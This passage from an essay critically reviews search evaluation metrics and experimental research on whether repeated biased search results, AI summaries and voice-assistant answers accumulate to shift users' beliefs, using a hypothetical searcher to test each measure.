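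The total is not enough if the effect of a search depends on when it happens. Suppose Ruth gets A first in fifty searches and then B first in the next fifty, while her neighbour gets A and B first alternately. Both end the year with 50% of their attention on each group and a signed score of zero. If early impressions last, Ruth may have settled on A's view of backs by June and interpreted everything she read afterwards accordingly. If they fade, she may finish the year closer to B's view. Either way, she differs from her neighbour, and only the order of their searches would show it.

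Even the full sequence of rankings may not show how a person was affected, because two people could see identical lists in the same order and react differently if only one trusts the engine. A log of rankings doesn't record trust, so an auditor would have to measure it separately. Measures that cover whole sessions or add up each source's exposure over many queries may recover part of what nDCG leaves out, but they are also calculated from what the engine displayed.

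All these figures measure attention rather than harm. If A were public hospitals and B were companies selling miracle cures, S would be the best of the three engines for Ruth and U would do a serious disservice to half its users, but the relevance score would be 1 in every case.

### Nobody designed nDCG to measure harm

An information retrieval researcher could fairly object that this criticism faults relevance scores for not measuring something they were never meant to measure. Voorhees writes that the Cranfield tradition exists to compare systems, and that the absolute value of a score is "not meaningful". It changes with the assessor, and scores from different collections can't be compared. Comparisons between systems are much more stable. Voorhees describes an experiment with three independent sets of judgements for each of 48 TREC topics. The assessors often disagreed about which documents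 were relevant, but the search systems ranked in nearly the same order whichever judgements the researchers used.

A high nDCG can also be weak evidence that a ranker is good. In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) proved that, with the usual logarithmic discount, the standard score for a whole ranked list approaches 1 as the number of items grows, however good or bad the ranker. Comparing scores can still reliably show which of two rankers is better, which fits Voorhees's advice to trust the comparison more than the number. Scoring only the first ten results avoids the problem.

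The reply is right that nDCG does its job if it measures how well an engine finds relevant pages. The mistake is to treat a high score as evidence that the engine is good for its users, and specialists' own descriptions can encourage this. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defines such a metric's role as giving a single value for how useful a ranking is to a user or a population of users. He defends nDCG and similar scores against critics who want their possible values to be evenly spaced, arguing that researchers may assign any number to a ranking if they have an outside reason for choosing it. By that standard, giving the same number to all 252 arrangements of A and B requires a reason to think them equally useful. There probably is such a reason for one search by a patient reader. It is much harder to find a reason why 100 lists with A on top should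 be as useful to Ruth as 100 lists that alternate between A and B.

Using nDCG only to compare systems does not remove the problem either, because engineers use those comparisons to choose which system to release. In the example, S, T and U tie, so the choice depends on something else, such as speed or advertising revenue. Suppose instead that assessors give A's pages a 3 and B's a 2, perhaps because clinics can afford better writers. A list with A first still scores 1, but a list with B first now scores 0.89, so T and U both average 0.94. A team that released the highest-scoring engine would pick S, and all its users would see A first all year, even though nobody had decided that they should.

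The usual ways of improving or checking a relevance score would not catch this. Chen and Sakai report that researchers often validate a metric by how well it agrees with users' satisfaction, which the field regards as close to an ideal standard. But Ruth was satisfied with every search. Better judges would not help her either. Some companies and researchers now have language models grade documents in place of people, and Soboroff objects that no ranker can then score higher than the model that graded the documents. Even an infallible judge, asked about Ruth's ten pages one at a time, would mark all ten as relevant.

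## Do measures that span many queries fill the gap?

A relevance score treats each list separately, so the obvious remedy is a measure that covers many lists at once. Researchers have built several, some to predict whether searchers are satisfied and others to protect the people whose pages compete for attention. A measure's purpose affects which searches it adds together. The three imaginary engines can be used to test these measures. S puts group A's pages first for everybody, T uses a new coin toss for each query to decide which group comes first, and U uses one toss per user for all of that user's queries. To detect Ruth's reading becoming narrower over a year, a measure would at least have to distinguish U from T.

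### Usefulness over a session

People often need several queries to find what they want. Session DCG, which Järvelin and others proposed in 2008, computes DCG for each query in turn and gives later queries less weight:

session DCG = DCG₁ + DCG₂/(1 + log₄ 2) + DCG₃/(1 + log₄ 3) + …

The second query counts for 67% of the first and the fourth for 50%, on the reasoning that an engine does its job poorly if a searcher has to keep rephrasing. The base of the logarithm, 4 here, is adjustable. Later user studies suggested the opposite weighting. Chen, Dou and Mao (2024) explain in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* that people's satisfaction with a whole session depends more on its latest queries, so "recency-aware" measures give those the most weight. Of the session measures they review, the recency-aware ones correlated most strongly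 with users' own satisfaction ratings.

Every query has a DCG of 4.54 under S, T and U, so a session of four queries scores 12.4 whichever engine Ruth uses. The three engines would also tie under any other set of weights.

Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of measure treat the sequence of queries as fixed, even though a better engine might have made the later ones unnecessary. Their measure joins everything the user reads in a session into one long text. The credit for relevant material falls linearly with its position in that text, reaching zero at the longest length anyone would read. They divide the total by the score of an ideal session, in which all the relevant pages come first.

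Search companies rarely have human judgements for real sessions, so the measure uses clicks to infer relevance. If someone ignores a page under the query "Apple" and clicks it a minute later under "MacBook", the page counts as relevant to both. This corrects for some of what people miss, but a page that Ruth never clicks can't enter the ideal session. If patients' accounts of back pain never appear in her results, their absence doesn't lower the engine's score.

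The standard version of the measure doesn't penalize repetition either. A relevant page that appears under two queries is counted twice, partly because people like to find a page again where they left it. That is reasonable for someone looking for a page she has already read, but much less so for someone who needs a second opinion.

A session is also very short compared with a year. The usual definition ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and sessions in the two datasets used by Chen and colleagues averaged 3.4 and 3.2 queries. Session measures therefore reflect the searcher's interest in finishing a task quickly. They add up how useful the results were, so Ruth's sessions would score well because her results were useful every time.

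### The fault that made Bing more money

Companies can follow their users for much longer than a session. In an online controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a service and compares what they do. Balog and Zhai describe such tests as the most direct and reliable way to measure quality from the perspective of the companies that run them, but companies can make serious mistakes in choosing what to count.

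In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) describe a bug in one such experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by over 10% because people searched again when they hadn't found what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by over 30% because people clicked on more advertisements when the ordinary results were so bad. Bing's executives had long-term goals of increasing the company's share of queries and its revenue per search, so by those standards the bug looked like a success.

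To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

The design of the experiment fixes the number of users, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise if satisfied people come back more often. Counting tasks would have been preferable to counting sessions, but there was no good way to identify a task. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in the textbook chapter *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience, since revenue alone would reward covering the site in advertisements.

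Sessions per user can also mislead if the experiment is short. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, gave half of 2.2 million users of a large commercial search engine a deliberately worse ranking for 47 days. Its nDCG was about three points lower on a 100-point scale. Sessions per user rose for the first three days and then declined, and the difference took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Among the users who met the most damaged results, sessions fell by about 5% within days and by 20% at worst. These users also began to use the engine for easier tasks. Navigational queries, which are searches for a known site such as Facebook, rose from around 40% of their searches to 64% by day 40.

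This is good evidence that a measure covering weeks of one person's behaviour can detect harm that a few days of data would hide. But the harm here was a loss of relevance, which nDCG had detected before the experiment began. S, T and U are equally relevant, so Ruth has no reason to visit any of them less often. If satisfying results also make her more trusting, sessions per user could rise as her reading narrows. That possibility is speculative, because Song and colleagues didn't vary the viewpoints in the results while holding relevance fixed.

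### Tracking a system over time

Academic evaluations have also begun to cover longer periods. In LongEval, a yearly campaign, research groups test their rankers on monthly snapshots of queries and pages from the French search engine Qwant. Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) report the results in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*. Teams could train on data up to February 2023, and the organisers then scored the same systems on later months. The nDCG of one team's ranker fell by about a third, from 0.546 in March to 0.368 in August.

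LongEval tests whether a ranker that worked well in March still works in August, when people type different queries and many of the pages have changed. It doesn't link one person's searches from month to month. S, T and U would all score 1 in every snapshot, so their change in score over time would be zero.

A simple baseline that moves a page up if it was relevant to the same query in the past came second in March, first in May and second in August, out of more than 40 entries. Cancellieri and colleagues derive relevance from users' clicks, so the baseline brings back what people clicked before. Most searchers may well want that, but it also means an engine can do very well in a longitudinal evaluation by showing the same pages again.

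### Averaging the viewpoint

None of these measures records what the pages are for or against. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) do so in *Quantifying Search Bias*, a study of political searches on Twitter during the 2016 US primaries. Each tweet gets a score from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic), based on the leaning of the account that posted it. They then calculate three quantities for a query:

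- **Input bias** is the average score of all the tweets that match the query, before any ranking.
- **Output bias** takes the average score of the top result, then of the top two, then of the top three, and so on down the list, and averages those averages. Higher results count for more because they enter more of them.
- **Ranking bias** is the output bias minus the input bias.

To get a time-averaged figure, they repeat the calculation on many snapshots of the same query. They collected the top 20 results for each of 25 queries every ten minutes over eight days, which gave 28,800 snapshots.

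Separating input from ranking answers a question the Glasgow workshops left open, which is whether MonoT5 created the tilt towards European men or inherited it from Wikipedia. On Twitter, the answer depended on the query. Results for "Bernie Sanders" had an output bias of 0.71, but the matching tweets already averaged 0.55, so the ranking added only 0.16. Tweets matching "Lindsey Graham" leaned slightly Democratic at 0.07, while the top results leaned clearly Republican at −0.45. The wording of the query also mattered, since "republican debate" scored 0.53 and "#gopdebate" scored 0.04, though both refer to the same event.

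If each of A's pages scores +1 and each of B's scores −1, a list with A first has an output bias of +0.65, and its mirror image has −0.65. The bias calculated earlier with DCG's discounts was only 0.30 because DCG puts 65% of the weight on the top five places, while this formula puts 82% there. The time average is +0.65 for S and close to zero for T. For U it depends on who collects the snapshots. An auditor who uses one account will get the same value every time, either +0.65 or −0.65, and may think U favours one side for everybody. An auditor who pools many accounts will get about zero and may conclude that U is balanced.

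Kulshrestha and colleagues searched without logging in, from one part of the internet, to remove personalisation. That was the right choice for studying the bias that everyone shares, but it also removes any effect of U. The formula could be applied to U without changes. Averaged over Ruth's own hundred searches instead of a hundred snapshots of one query, it would give either +0.65 or −0.65 under U, and usually between −0.13 and +0.13 under T. The measure protects both the searcher and the candidates, since they all have an interest in results that aren't slanted.

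Scoring viewpoints requires labels. Gezici and colleagues chose equal space for both sides as their baseline partly because labelling all the pages behind each ranking to find the true proportions would have cost too much. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, try to avoid human labels. They have a language model write articles for both sides of a question, use these to find the main line of disagreement, and place real pages along it. Their measure, DUO, measures how varied the viewpoints are among the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, giving more weight to earlier places. It runs from 0 for the most balanced order of those pages to 1 for the least balanced.

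DUO scores one list at a time and gives A first and B first the same worst possible score of 1, so it can't separate any of the three engines. It also compares a list only with other orders of the same pages, so it can't penalise an engine for leaving out a viewpoint altogether. But it is the only measure here that researchers have tested against a change of opinion. American adults rated their agreement with a statement from −3 to 3, saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and rated it again. For the test, Ziems and colleagues had to add a sign to DUO to show which side the list favoured.

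Across all 225 trials with real web pages, the list's bias didn't significantly predict the participant's later opinion (p = 0.25). In the 99 trials where the participant clicked at least one result, it did (p = 0.04). The difference makes sense, since a page is unlikely to persuade someone who hasn't opened it. The evidence is still fairly weak, because participants chose whether to click after seeing the list. Those who clicked may differ from those who didn't, so this comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

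### Fairness to the pages

A larger group of measures starts from the interests of whoever wrote the pages. Retrievability is the share of a large set of queries for which a document appears in, say, the top ten. Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025), in *T-Retrievability*, use a version that gives more credit for higher places:

retrievability of a document = average over all queries of 1/log(1 + rank)

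A Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, then summarises how unevenly a ranker treats the documents. It is 0 if every document is equally easy to reach and approaches 1 if only a few can be reached.

Some inequality in attention is deserved, because good pages answer more questions than bad ones. Chang and colleagues therefore sort queries into topics, calculate a Gini coefficient within each, and report the lowest, average and highest. On about 100,000 real Bing queries, this changed which ranker looked fairest. Over the whole collection, the neural ranker SPLADE was the most even, with a Gini coefficient of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for MonoT5. Within topics, MonoT5 had the lowest average, at 0.28, and SPLADE the highest, at 0.31. Which ranker seems to spread attention more fairly can therefore depend on how finely the queries are divided into topics.

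Suppose all of Ruth's queries return the same ten pages, and the pages within each group rotate positions. The top-ten version of retrievability gives every page a perfect score under all three engines, since all ten always appear. The rank-sensitive version gives S a Gini coefficient of 0.15. Over many users, it gives both T and U a coefficient of about zero, because the query set doesn't record who typed each query.

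Fair-ranking research compares the attention a page gets with the attention it deserves. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) consider an engine that may return a different order each time someone types the same query. A page's expected exposure is its average share of attention over those orders. Their ideal is that equally relevant pages have equal expected exposure, and an engine's penalty is the sum of the squared differences from that ideal. No fixed order can meet that ideal when several pages are equally relevant, so they favour engines that vary the order.

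Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, add up attention over a whole series of rankings, which may come from different queries:

unfairness = sum over pages of |total attention received − total relevance|

In "Equity of Attention" (2018), Biega and colleagues compare the total attention a page receives across many rankings with its total relevance. Both totals use the same scale, so a page with a tenth of the relevance should receive a tenth of the attention. They call this amortised fairness, because a page that loses out in one ranking can be compensated in a later one. Their method reorders each new list to reduce the accumulated unfairness while keeping nDCG above a chosen level, and they tested it on Airbnb listings.

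In Ruth's case, each of the ten equally relevant pages should get 10% of the attention. Under S, A's pages get 13% each and B's get 7%, so both measures penalise S. Neither penalises T or U when it covers everybody's searches. An Airbnb host would have no complaint about that on exposure alone, because a hundred views from one returning traveller count the same as one view each from a hundred travellers, though the host may well prefer the hundred travellers. The difference matters a great deal to readers. Pooling users is appropriate if the aim is to protect the pages, but it hides what happens to Ruth.

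Exposure measures have one important advantage over nDCG in that they can detect an omission, as long as the missing pages are in the collection and an assessor has judged them relevant. Suppose ten clinic pages and ten patients' accounts are all relevant to Ruth's query, and the engine only ever returns the clinic pages. nDCG is still 1, but an exposure measure gives a large penalty because the accounts should receive half of the exposure and receive none.

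### Crossing readers with pages

Recommender systems have users but no queries, so their evaluators tend to track who saw what. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, calculate each item's exposure to each user and compare it with a target in which equally relevant items have equal exposure. They combine the differences in six ways, taking users individually, in groups or all together, and items individually or in groups. They are concerned that a system could treat items fairly overall and still, for example, show well-paid jobs mainly to men.

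The point at which the averaging happens is important. If an auditor squares the difference for each user before averaging, opposite tilts can't cancel. If the auditor averages over users first, they can. For group A's share of attention, the results are as follows:

| Version | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user separately | 0.022 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Users in two groups, such as men and women | 0.022 | 0 | about 0 |
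| All users together | 0.022 | 0 | about 0 |

The value 0.022 is the square of 0.149, the difference between A's share and one half. The first and last rows together distinguish all three engines, which no single row does. S is unfair in both rows, T is unfair in neither, and U is unfair only when the auditor looks at each user separately.

The middle row shows how much the result depends on choosing the right groups. U's coin has nothing to do with gender, so comparing men with women reveals nothing. Real personalisation isn't random and may follow location, age or past clicks. An auditor would find the skew only if they happened to group users by the relevant characteristic.

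Squaring also removes the direction, so Ruth and a neighbour with exactly the opposite results would look the same. The calculation uses the system's probabilities at one moment rather than a history, so it shows how a recommender would treat Ruth today. That is a good guide to her year only if the system stays the same.

### What no single measure combines

To detect cumulative epistemic harm to someone like Ruth, a measure would have to be calculated per person, so that different users' tilts don't cancel out, and signed, so that it distinguishes a consistent tilt from one that keeps changing sides. It would have to account for perspectives that never appear in the results. Researchers would also need to have shown that it predicts what people believe.

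| Measure | Per person | Signed | Registers omissions | Tied to beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session DCG and recency-aware measures | within one session | no | no | no, satisfaction only |
| Sessions per user | yes | no | no | no |
| LongEval's change in nDCG | no | no | no | no |
| Time-averaged search bias | no | yes | for labelled sides only | no |
| DUO | no | only with a sign added | no | partly, after one search |
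| Retrievability | no | no | for pages in the collection | no |
| Expected exposure and amortised fairness | no | no | for pages judged relevant | no |
| Joint multisided fairness | in some versions | no | for items judged relevant | no |

None of these measures has all four, and none has even three without qualification. Some of the gaps look fairly easy to close. Bing's engineers already follow individual users for weeks, and Kulshrestha and colleagues' formula would work on one person's searches if someone supplied the log and the labels. Song and colleagues note that anyone who clears their browser's cookies becomes a new user in the records. Even so, the records are probably good enough to distinguish U from T.

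Omissions are harder to measure. Every measure in the table that detects them requires someone to list what could have appeared. A signed score from −1 to +1 can represent only two sides, so it would miss the absence of a third perspective that nobody had labeled, even over a thousand searches.

Measures computed from rankings alone cannot show what people believe. Ziems and colleagues could connect their measure to opinions only by asking people what they thought before and after a single search. A signed total over a hundred searches might predict beliefs better, but that depends on whether the effects of separate searches accumulate.

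## Do repeated biased searches change beliefs more than one?

Most experiments on biased rankings test a single search. They show how much one biased list can change people's beliefs, which gives a baseline for judging what a second or third list adds.

### One biased search

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 voters in the United States and India. Participants read short biographies of election candidates, then said whom they would vote for before and after using a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group's list began with the pages most favourable to candidate A and another's with those most favourable to candidate B. Votes tended to move towards the candidate the list favoured, which the researchers called the search engine manipulation effect (SEME).

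Katharina Zweig's *Watching the watchers* (2017), a critique for AlgorithmWatch, gives the votes from the first experiment, in which Americans chose between two Australian politicians, A and B, whom they barely knew. Each group had 34 people. The list favouring A raised A's support from 8 people to 22, but the list favouring B raised B's only from 23 to 24. In a control group whose list alternated between the two, A's support fell from 17 to 14.

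A much larger online study with the same politicians gave more consistent results. The list favouring A moved 25% of its group towards A, and the list favouring B moved 13% towards B. The control group drifted 6% towards A, probably because A came across as the better candidate. Compared with the control group, each biased list made a difference of 19 percentage points.

The effect was much smaller in India, where 2,150 people chose among three candidates shortly before a real election. They knew the candidates and cared about the result. Each biased list raised support for the candidate it favored by 2 to 4 percentage points.

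### What "vote manipulation power" measures

Epstein and his co-authors report their results as vote manipulation power, or VMP:

VMP = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before × 100

If 50 people in 100 support a candidate before a search and 60 do afterwards, the VMP is 20%, but support has risen by only 10 percentage points.

Zweig objects that VMP adds up the gains from lists favouring different candidates, although a search engine could favour only one of them at a time. In the first experiment, one list gained its favoured candidate 14 votes and the other gained its candidate 1. Dividing those 15 votes by the 31 people who already supported the favoured candidates gives a VMP of 48%, but 15 is 22% of the 68 people in the two groups. Epstein and Robertson also described VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which makes the effect sound about twice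 as large as it is.

With three candidates, VMP can exceed 100%. Zweig imagines three groups of 600 people in which the favoured candidate rises from 200 votes to 420 in each group, a VMP of 110%. In India the VMP was 10.6%. According to Zweig, Epstein and Robertson's claim that biased rankings can shift undecided voters' preferences by "20% or more" comes from reanalysing the Indian data without the people who turned against the candidate their list favoured. The often-quoted 80% figure comes from one of many demographic subgroups, and anyone who checks enough small subgroups will find a few extreme values by chance.

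The researchers reply that VMP describes a margin of victory. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* (2024) explains that VMP equals the final margin if a group starts evenly split. If 10 voters in 100 switch, a 50–50 tie becomes 60–40, a margin of 20. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) similarly translate a VMP of 39% into 19.5 switched votes per 100. In a later paper, Epstein's group mentions Zweig's criticism in one sentence, notes that the criticism was not peer reviewed, and argues that the group's experiments may understate the real effect because each covered only one search.

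This answer works for a two-candidate race that starts level, but not for the Indian election or for beliefs unrelated to voting. There is no margin of victory when Ruth changes her mind about back surgery, so the share of people who change their minds is a more useful figure for cases like hers.

### Does the order matter, or what people read?

A biased ranking could influence people in two ways. They may give more weight to whatever they read first, or they may read only the top few results, which all favor the same side. Epstein and Robertson's experiments can't separate these explanations, because one side dominated the first page of results.

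Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, tried to isolate the effect of result order. They gave 364 people with mild opinions ten search results on a question such as whether zoos should exist or whether obesity is a disease. Five results supported the proposition and five opposed it, and only their order varied, from well mixed to all of one side first. After reading, 70% of participants had changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The average size of the change didn't differ significantly between the orders, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by odds of about 8.6 to 1.

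This result is weaker evidence against SEME than it looks, even though the researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. The main test ignored the direction in which people moved. Draws and colleagues had planned to use signed changes but switched to absolute ones, because half the lists favoured each side and the signed changes would have cancelled out. With absolute changes, someone who moves a point towards the favoured side counts the same as someone who moves a point away from it.

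They also compared the two most lopsided orders, keeping the direction of each change in belief. Average support rose by 0.50 points among people who saw the five supporting pages first and fell by 0.17 points among those who saw the five opposing pages first (p = 0.01). This comparison was unplanned, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test, but it addresses the question more directly and suggests that the order had some influence.

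That influence probably came from what people read. Supporting pages made up 74% of the pages people opened when supporting pages came first, compared with 32% when opposing pages came first. The larger the share of supporting pages someone opened, the more supportive that person became (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of supporting and opposing pages, the order made no detectable difference. People chose which pages to open, so the correlation doesn't prove that reading caused the change. But it fits Ziems and colleagues' finding that a biased list predicted opinions only among people who clicked on something. If this explanation is right, a ranking influences Ruth mainly by changing which pages she reads.

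### One-sided AI summaries

An AI summary, a machine-written answer shown with the search results, can influence people who never open a page. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

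People who saw a summary of the benefits rated the topic 0.38 points higher on a six-point scale than people who saw no summary, and those who saw a summary of the harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Both effects are modest but clear, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of in the middle moved attitudes a little further, but made no significant difference to what people said they would do or which policies they supported.

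The summaries contained only information already in the results below them, so selecting what to include was enough to change people's opinions. That change is one of the two conditions for epistemic harm. Whether it left people worse off depends on the topic. For example, a more favorable view of raw milk is easier to call a harm than a more favorable view of fluoridation.

Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment could not click on anything, and a typical person finished the whole study in under five minutes. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) also tested a single exposure, and found that biased AI answers strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, though less among people who had already heard of it. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade in Xu and colleagues' experiment, but harder to persuade in the later one.

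### Three biased searches in a row

Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested repetition most directly, in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*. In May 2016 they recruited Americans who were undecided about that year's presidential election. Half of the 528 people they analysed searched once and the other half searched three times. In each half, 88 people saw pages favouring Hillary Clinton first, 88 saw pages favouring Donald Trump first, and 88 saw a mixture.

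Each search offered 30 results over five pages and lasted up to 15 minutes. The researchers filled in the query, so everyone searched for both candidates by name. After every search, participants rated the candidates, marked their preference on an 11-point scale, and said whom they would vote for if they had to choose.

Combining the groups with biased lists gives 176 people who searched once and 176 who searched three times. The published percentages and test statistics imply the following numbers of supporters:

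| | Supporters of the favoured candidate | VMP | Shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-search group, before | 96 | | |
| One-search group, after | 107 | 11.5% | 0.62 |
| Three-search group, before | 84 | | |
| After the first search | 96 | 14.3% | 0.40 |
| After the second search | 101 | 20.2% | 0.58 |
| After the third search | 103 | 22.6% | 0.60 |

VMP was 22.6% after three searches and 11.5% after one, but this doesn't establish that three searches have twice the effect of one. The favoured candidates gained 19 supporters in the three-search group and 11 in the one-search group, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p is roughly 0.2). Epstein and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but their test statistic is the one that results from treating VMP as a share of the 176 people in each group. VMP is a share of the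 initial supporters, which makes it about twice as large as a share of the whole group would be.

The 11-point scale gives even less reason to think that three searches did more than one. People who searched once moved 0.62 points, slightly more than people who searched three times. The three-search group had moved 0.40 points after its first search, which was the same kind of search the other group did. This 0.22-point difference between the groups is presumably due to chance, and it is larger than the 0.20 points that the second and third searches added.

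The changes within the three-search group are better evidence because each person's later answers can be compared with their earlier ones. Support for the favoured candidate rose after every search, and the three shifts on the 11-point scale differed significantly (p = 0.004). The control group answered the questions just as often without moving towards either candidate, so repeated questioning alone probably didn't produce the rise. The questioning could still have interacted with the bias, because about a quarter of the people with biased lists appeared to notice the slant and may have guessed what the study was about.

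People's ratings changed mostly because they thought less of the candidate the rankings didn't favour. On a ten-point scale, their overall impression of that candidate was 0.67 points lower after one search and 0.81 lower after three. Their impression of the favoured candidate was 0.24 points higher after one search and 0.16 higher after three.

### Other products and unfamiliar candidates

The same paper describes two experiments from early 2024, in which Americans again chose between Australian politicians. In one, 483 people read three batches of posts on a mock version of X. In the biased groups, each batch of 14 posts included two alerts with bad news about one candidate. In the other experiment, 477 people questioned a mock voice assistant in three rounds and heard two answers per round.

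In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, Epstein, Newland and colleagues (2025) had 536 people use a search engine, a feed of posts and a voice assistant once each, in random order. For the 365 people in the biased groups, all three products favoured the same candidate.

The published figures again imply what share of people supported the favoured candidate at each stage:

| Experiment | Before | After one exposure | After two | After three | VMP after three |
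|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 48% | 55% | 57% | 59% | 22.6% |
| Batches of posts | 51% | 77% | 83% | 87% | 69.1% |
| Rounds of voice answers | 46% | 80% | 88% | 92% | 98.6% |
| Three different products | 48% | 69% | 76% | 81% | 66.7% |

The voice assistant's VMP of 98.6% means that support for the favoured candidate almost doubled, from 46% to 92%, not that the assistant converted almost everybody. That is still a remarkable change after six short answers.

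Searches had by far the smallest effect, but this doesn't show that search engines persuade people less than voice assistants do. The people in the search experiment rated their familiarity with Clinton and Trump at about 8 out of 10. Those in the other experiments knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, so they had no particular reason to hold on to a first choice they had made after reading two short biographies. Ruth's search about vitamin D may resemble choosing between unfamiliar candidates, but her search about years of back pain probably doesn't.

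### Are the effects additive?

Epstein and colleagues call the effects "additive" in both papers. Their data support the word if it means only that later exposures add something. The data don't fit the simplest model of cumulative harm, in which every search adds the same amount. The first search gained the favoured candidates 12 supporters, the second 5 and the third 2. Three equal gains of 12 would have produced a VMP of 43%, almost twice the actual figure. The gains on the 11-point scale also shrank, from 0.40 to 0.18 to 0.02.

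Gains have to shrink when hardly anyone remains to be persuaded. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling for the voice assistant, but it can't explain the search experiment, where 41% of people still preferred the other candidate at the end. One way to allow for the ceiling is to divide each gain by the number of people who had not yet come round:

| Experiment | First exposure | Second | Third |
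|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 13% | 6% | 3% |
| Batches of posts | 52% | 27% | 22% |
| Rounds of voice answers | 62% | 43% | 30% |
| Three different products | 40% | 22% | 20% |

The figures in each row fall with every further exposure. They would be roughly equal if every exposure had the same chance of persuading each remaining person. The most likely reason for the fall is that the people who are easiest to persuade change their minds after the first exposure.

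If this pattern continued, each further search would gain about 40% as many supporters as the one before. A hundred searches would then gain about 20 supporters out of 176 people, compared with 19 after three. Ruth's example is very different, because her confidence in surgery rises by twenty points in a hundred small, equal steps.

Three searches are far too few to establish such a curve, and the experiment may have made the later ones unusually weak. Participants spent 7.3 minutes on the first search but 5.1 on the third. A third of the results in the second list, and two thirds of those in the third, had already appeared in an earlier one. Repeated results can't fully explain the shrinking gains, though, because gains also shrank with the posts and the voice answers, which were new each time.

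All the exposures also concerned one question, asked repeatedly in one sitting. Ruth's hundred searches cover her back, her son's rash, vitamin D and many other topics. If each question has its own limit, small shifts on thirty questions could still add up to a considerable change in how she sees medicine. Beliefs that span many topics, such as the idea that clinics are the natural authority on health, could also keep changing after her view of surgery had settled. None of these experiments measured such a belief.

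The experiments have other weaknesses. Epstein and colleagues did not preregister the repeated-exposure experiments, so readers can't check whether the researchers chose their measures and exclusions in advance. They published the search data nine years after collecting them. They also say they don't know how long the shifts last, and an effect that disappeared by the next morning would be unlikely to accumulate over a year.

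### One answer or six

Asking people the same questions four times could affect their answers. Some may want to appear consistent, and others may assume the researchers expect their answers to change. An earlier experiment in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* avoids this problem. Epstein and colleagues had separate groups hear one, four or six answers from a mock voice assistant, and questioned each group only once before and once after.

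| Biased answers heard | VMP | Rise in support, in percentage points | Shift on the 11-point scale | Reported bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 43.8% | 23 | 1.09 | 4.9% |
| Four | 59.5% | 31 | 2.42 | 23.5% |
| Six | 65.8% | 34 | 2.46 | 40.7% |

This is probably the best evidence that repetition adds something, because repeated questioning can't explain the effect. It also confirms that the gains shrink, since the first answer raised support by 23 points and the next five together added only about 12. On the 11-point scale, six answers had barely more effect than four.

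Repetition also made the bias easier to notice. The share of participants who reported it rose from 4.9% after one answer to 40.7% after six. These figures are rough because the researchers asked only whether anything had "bothered" participants, to avoid suggesting the idea of bias.

It isn't clear that noticing the bias protects people. Among those who heard four answers, the VMP was 21.7% for people who reported bias and 75.0% for everyone else. Among those who heard six, the figures were nearly the same, at 63.3% and 67.4%. The pattern may even reverse with ranked lists. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* cites one of the 2015 experiments, in which the 8.6% of people who recognised the bias shifted further than the rest. People who notice bias may differ from others in many ways, so these comparisons can't show the effect of noticing it.

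Ruth would also find it harder to notice a pattern than these participants did. They heard up to six answers about the same two politicians within minutes, all favouring the same one. When the researchers made the second of six answers favour the other candidate, only 7.1% of people reported bias, and the VMP was still 50%. A mildly skewed search engine would often return exceptions like that, and Ruth's back searches might be months apart.

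### People who already have an opinion

Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, found much less evidence that the effects accumulate. They studied 1,321 people who already had an opinion on whether social networks are good for society, whether zoos should exist, whether homework is beneficial or whether students should wear uniforms. Each person made three searches on one of these questions and stated an opinion before the first search and after each one.

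Some of the lists were biased towards what the participant already believed. A supporter of zoos might see three or six supporting pages at the top. Other lists were balanced, put the opposing view first, or hid pages behind an extra click if they strongly agreed with the participant. Wang and Liu varied how many of the three lists were biased and when the biased ones appeared in the session.

On average, people ended 0.81 points closer to neutral on a scale from −3 to +3. Nearly all of that movement, 0.76 points, came after the first search. The second moved people another 0.08 points towards neutral and the third moved them 0.03 points back. Some individual changes were in opposite directions and cancel out in these averages. Ignoring direction, people moved an average of 0.81 points after the first search and about 0.4 after each of the others, so later searches still changed some people's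 beliefs.

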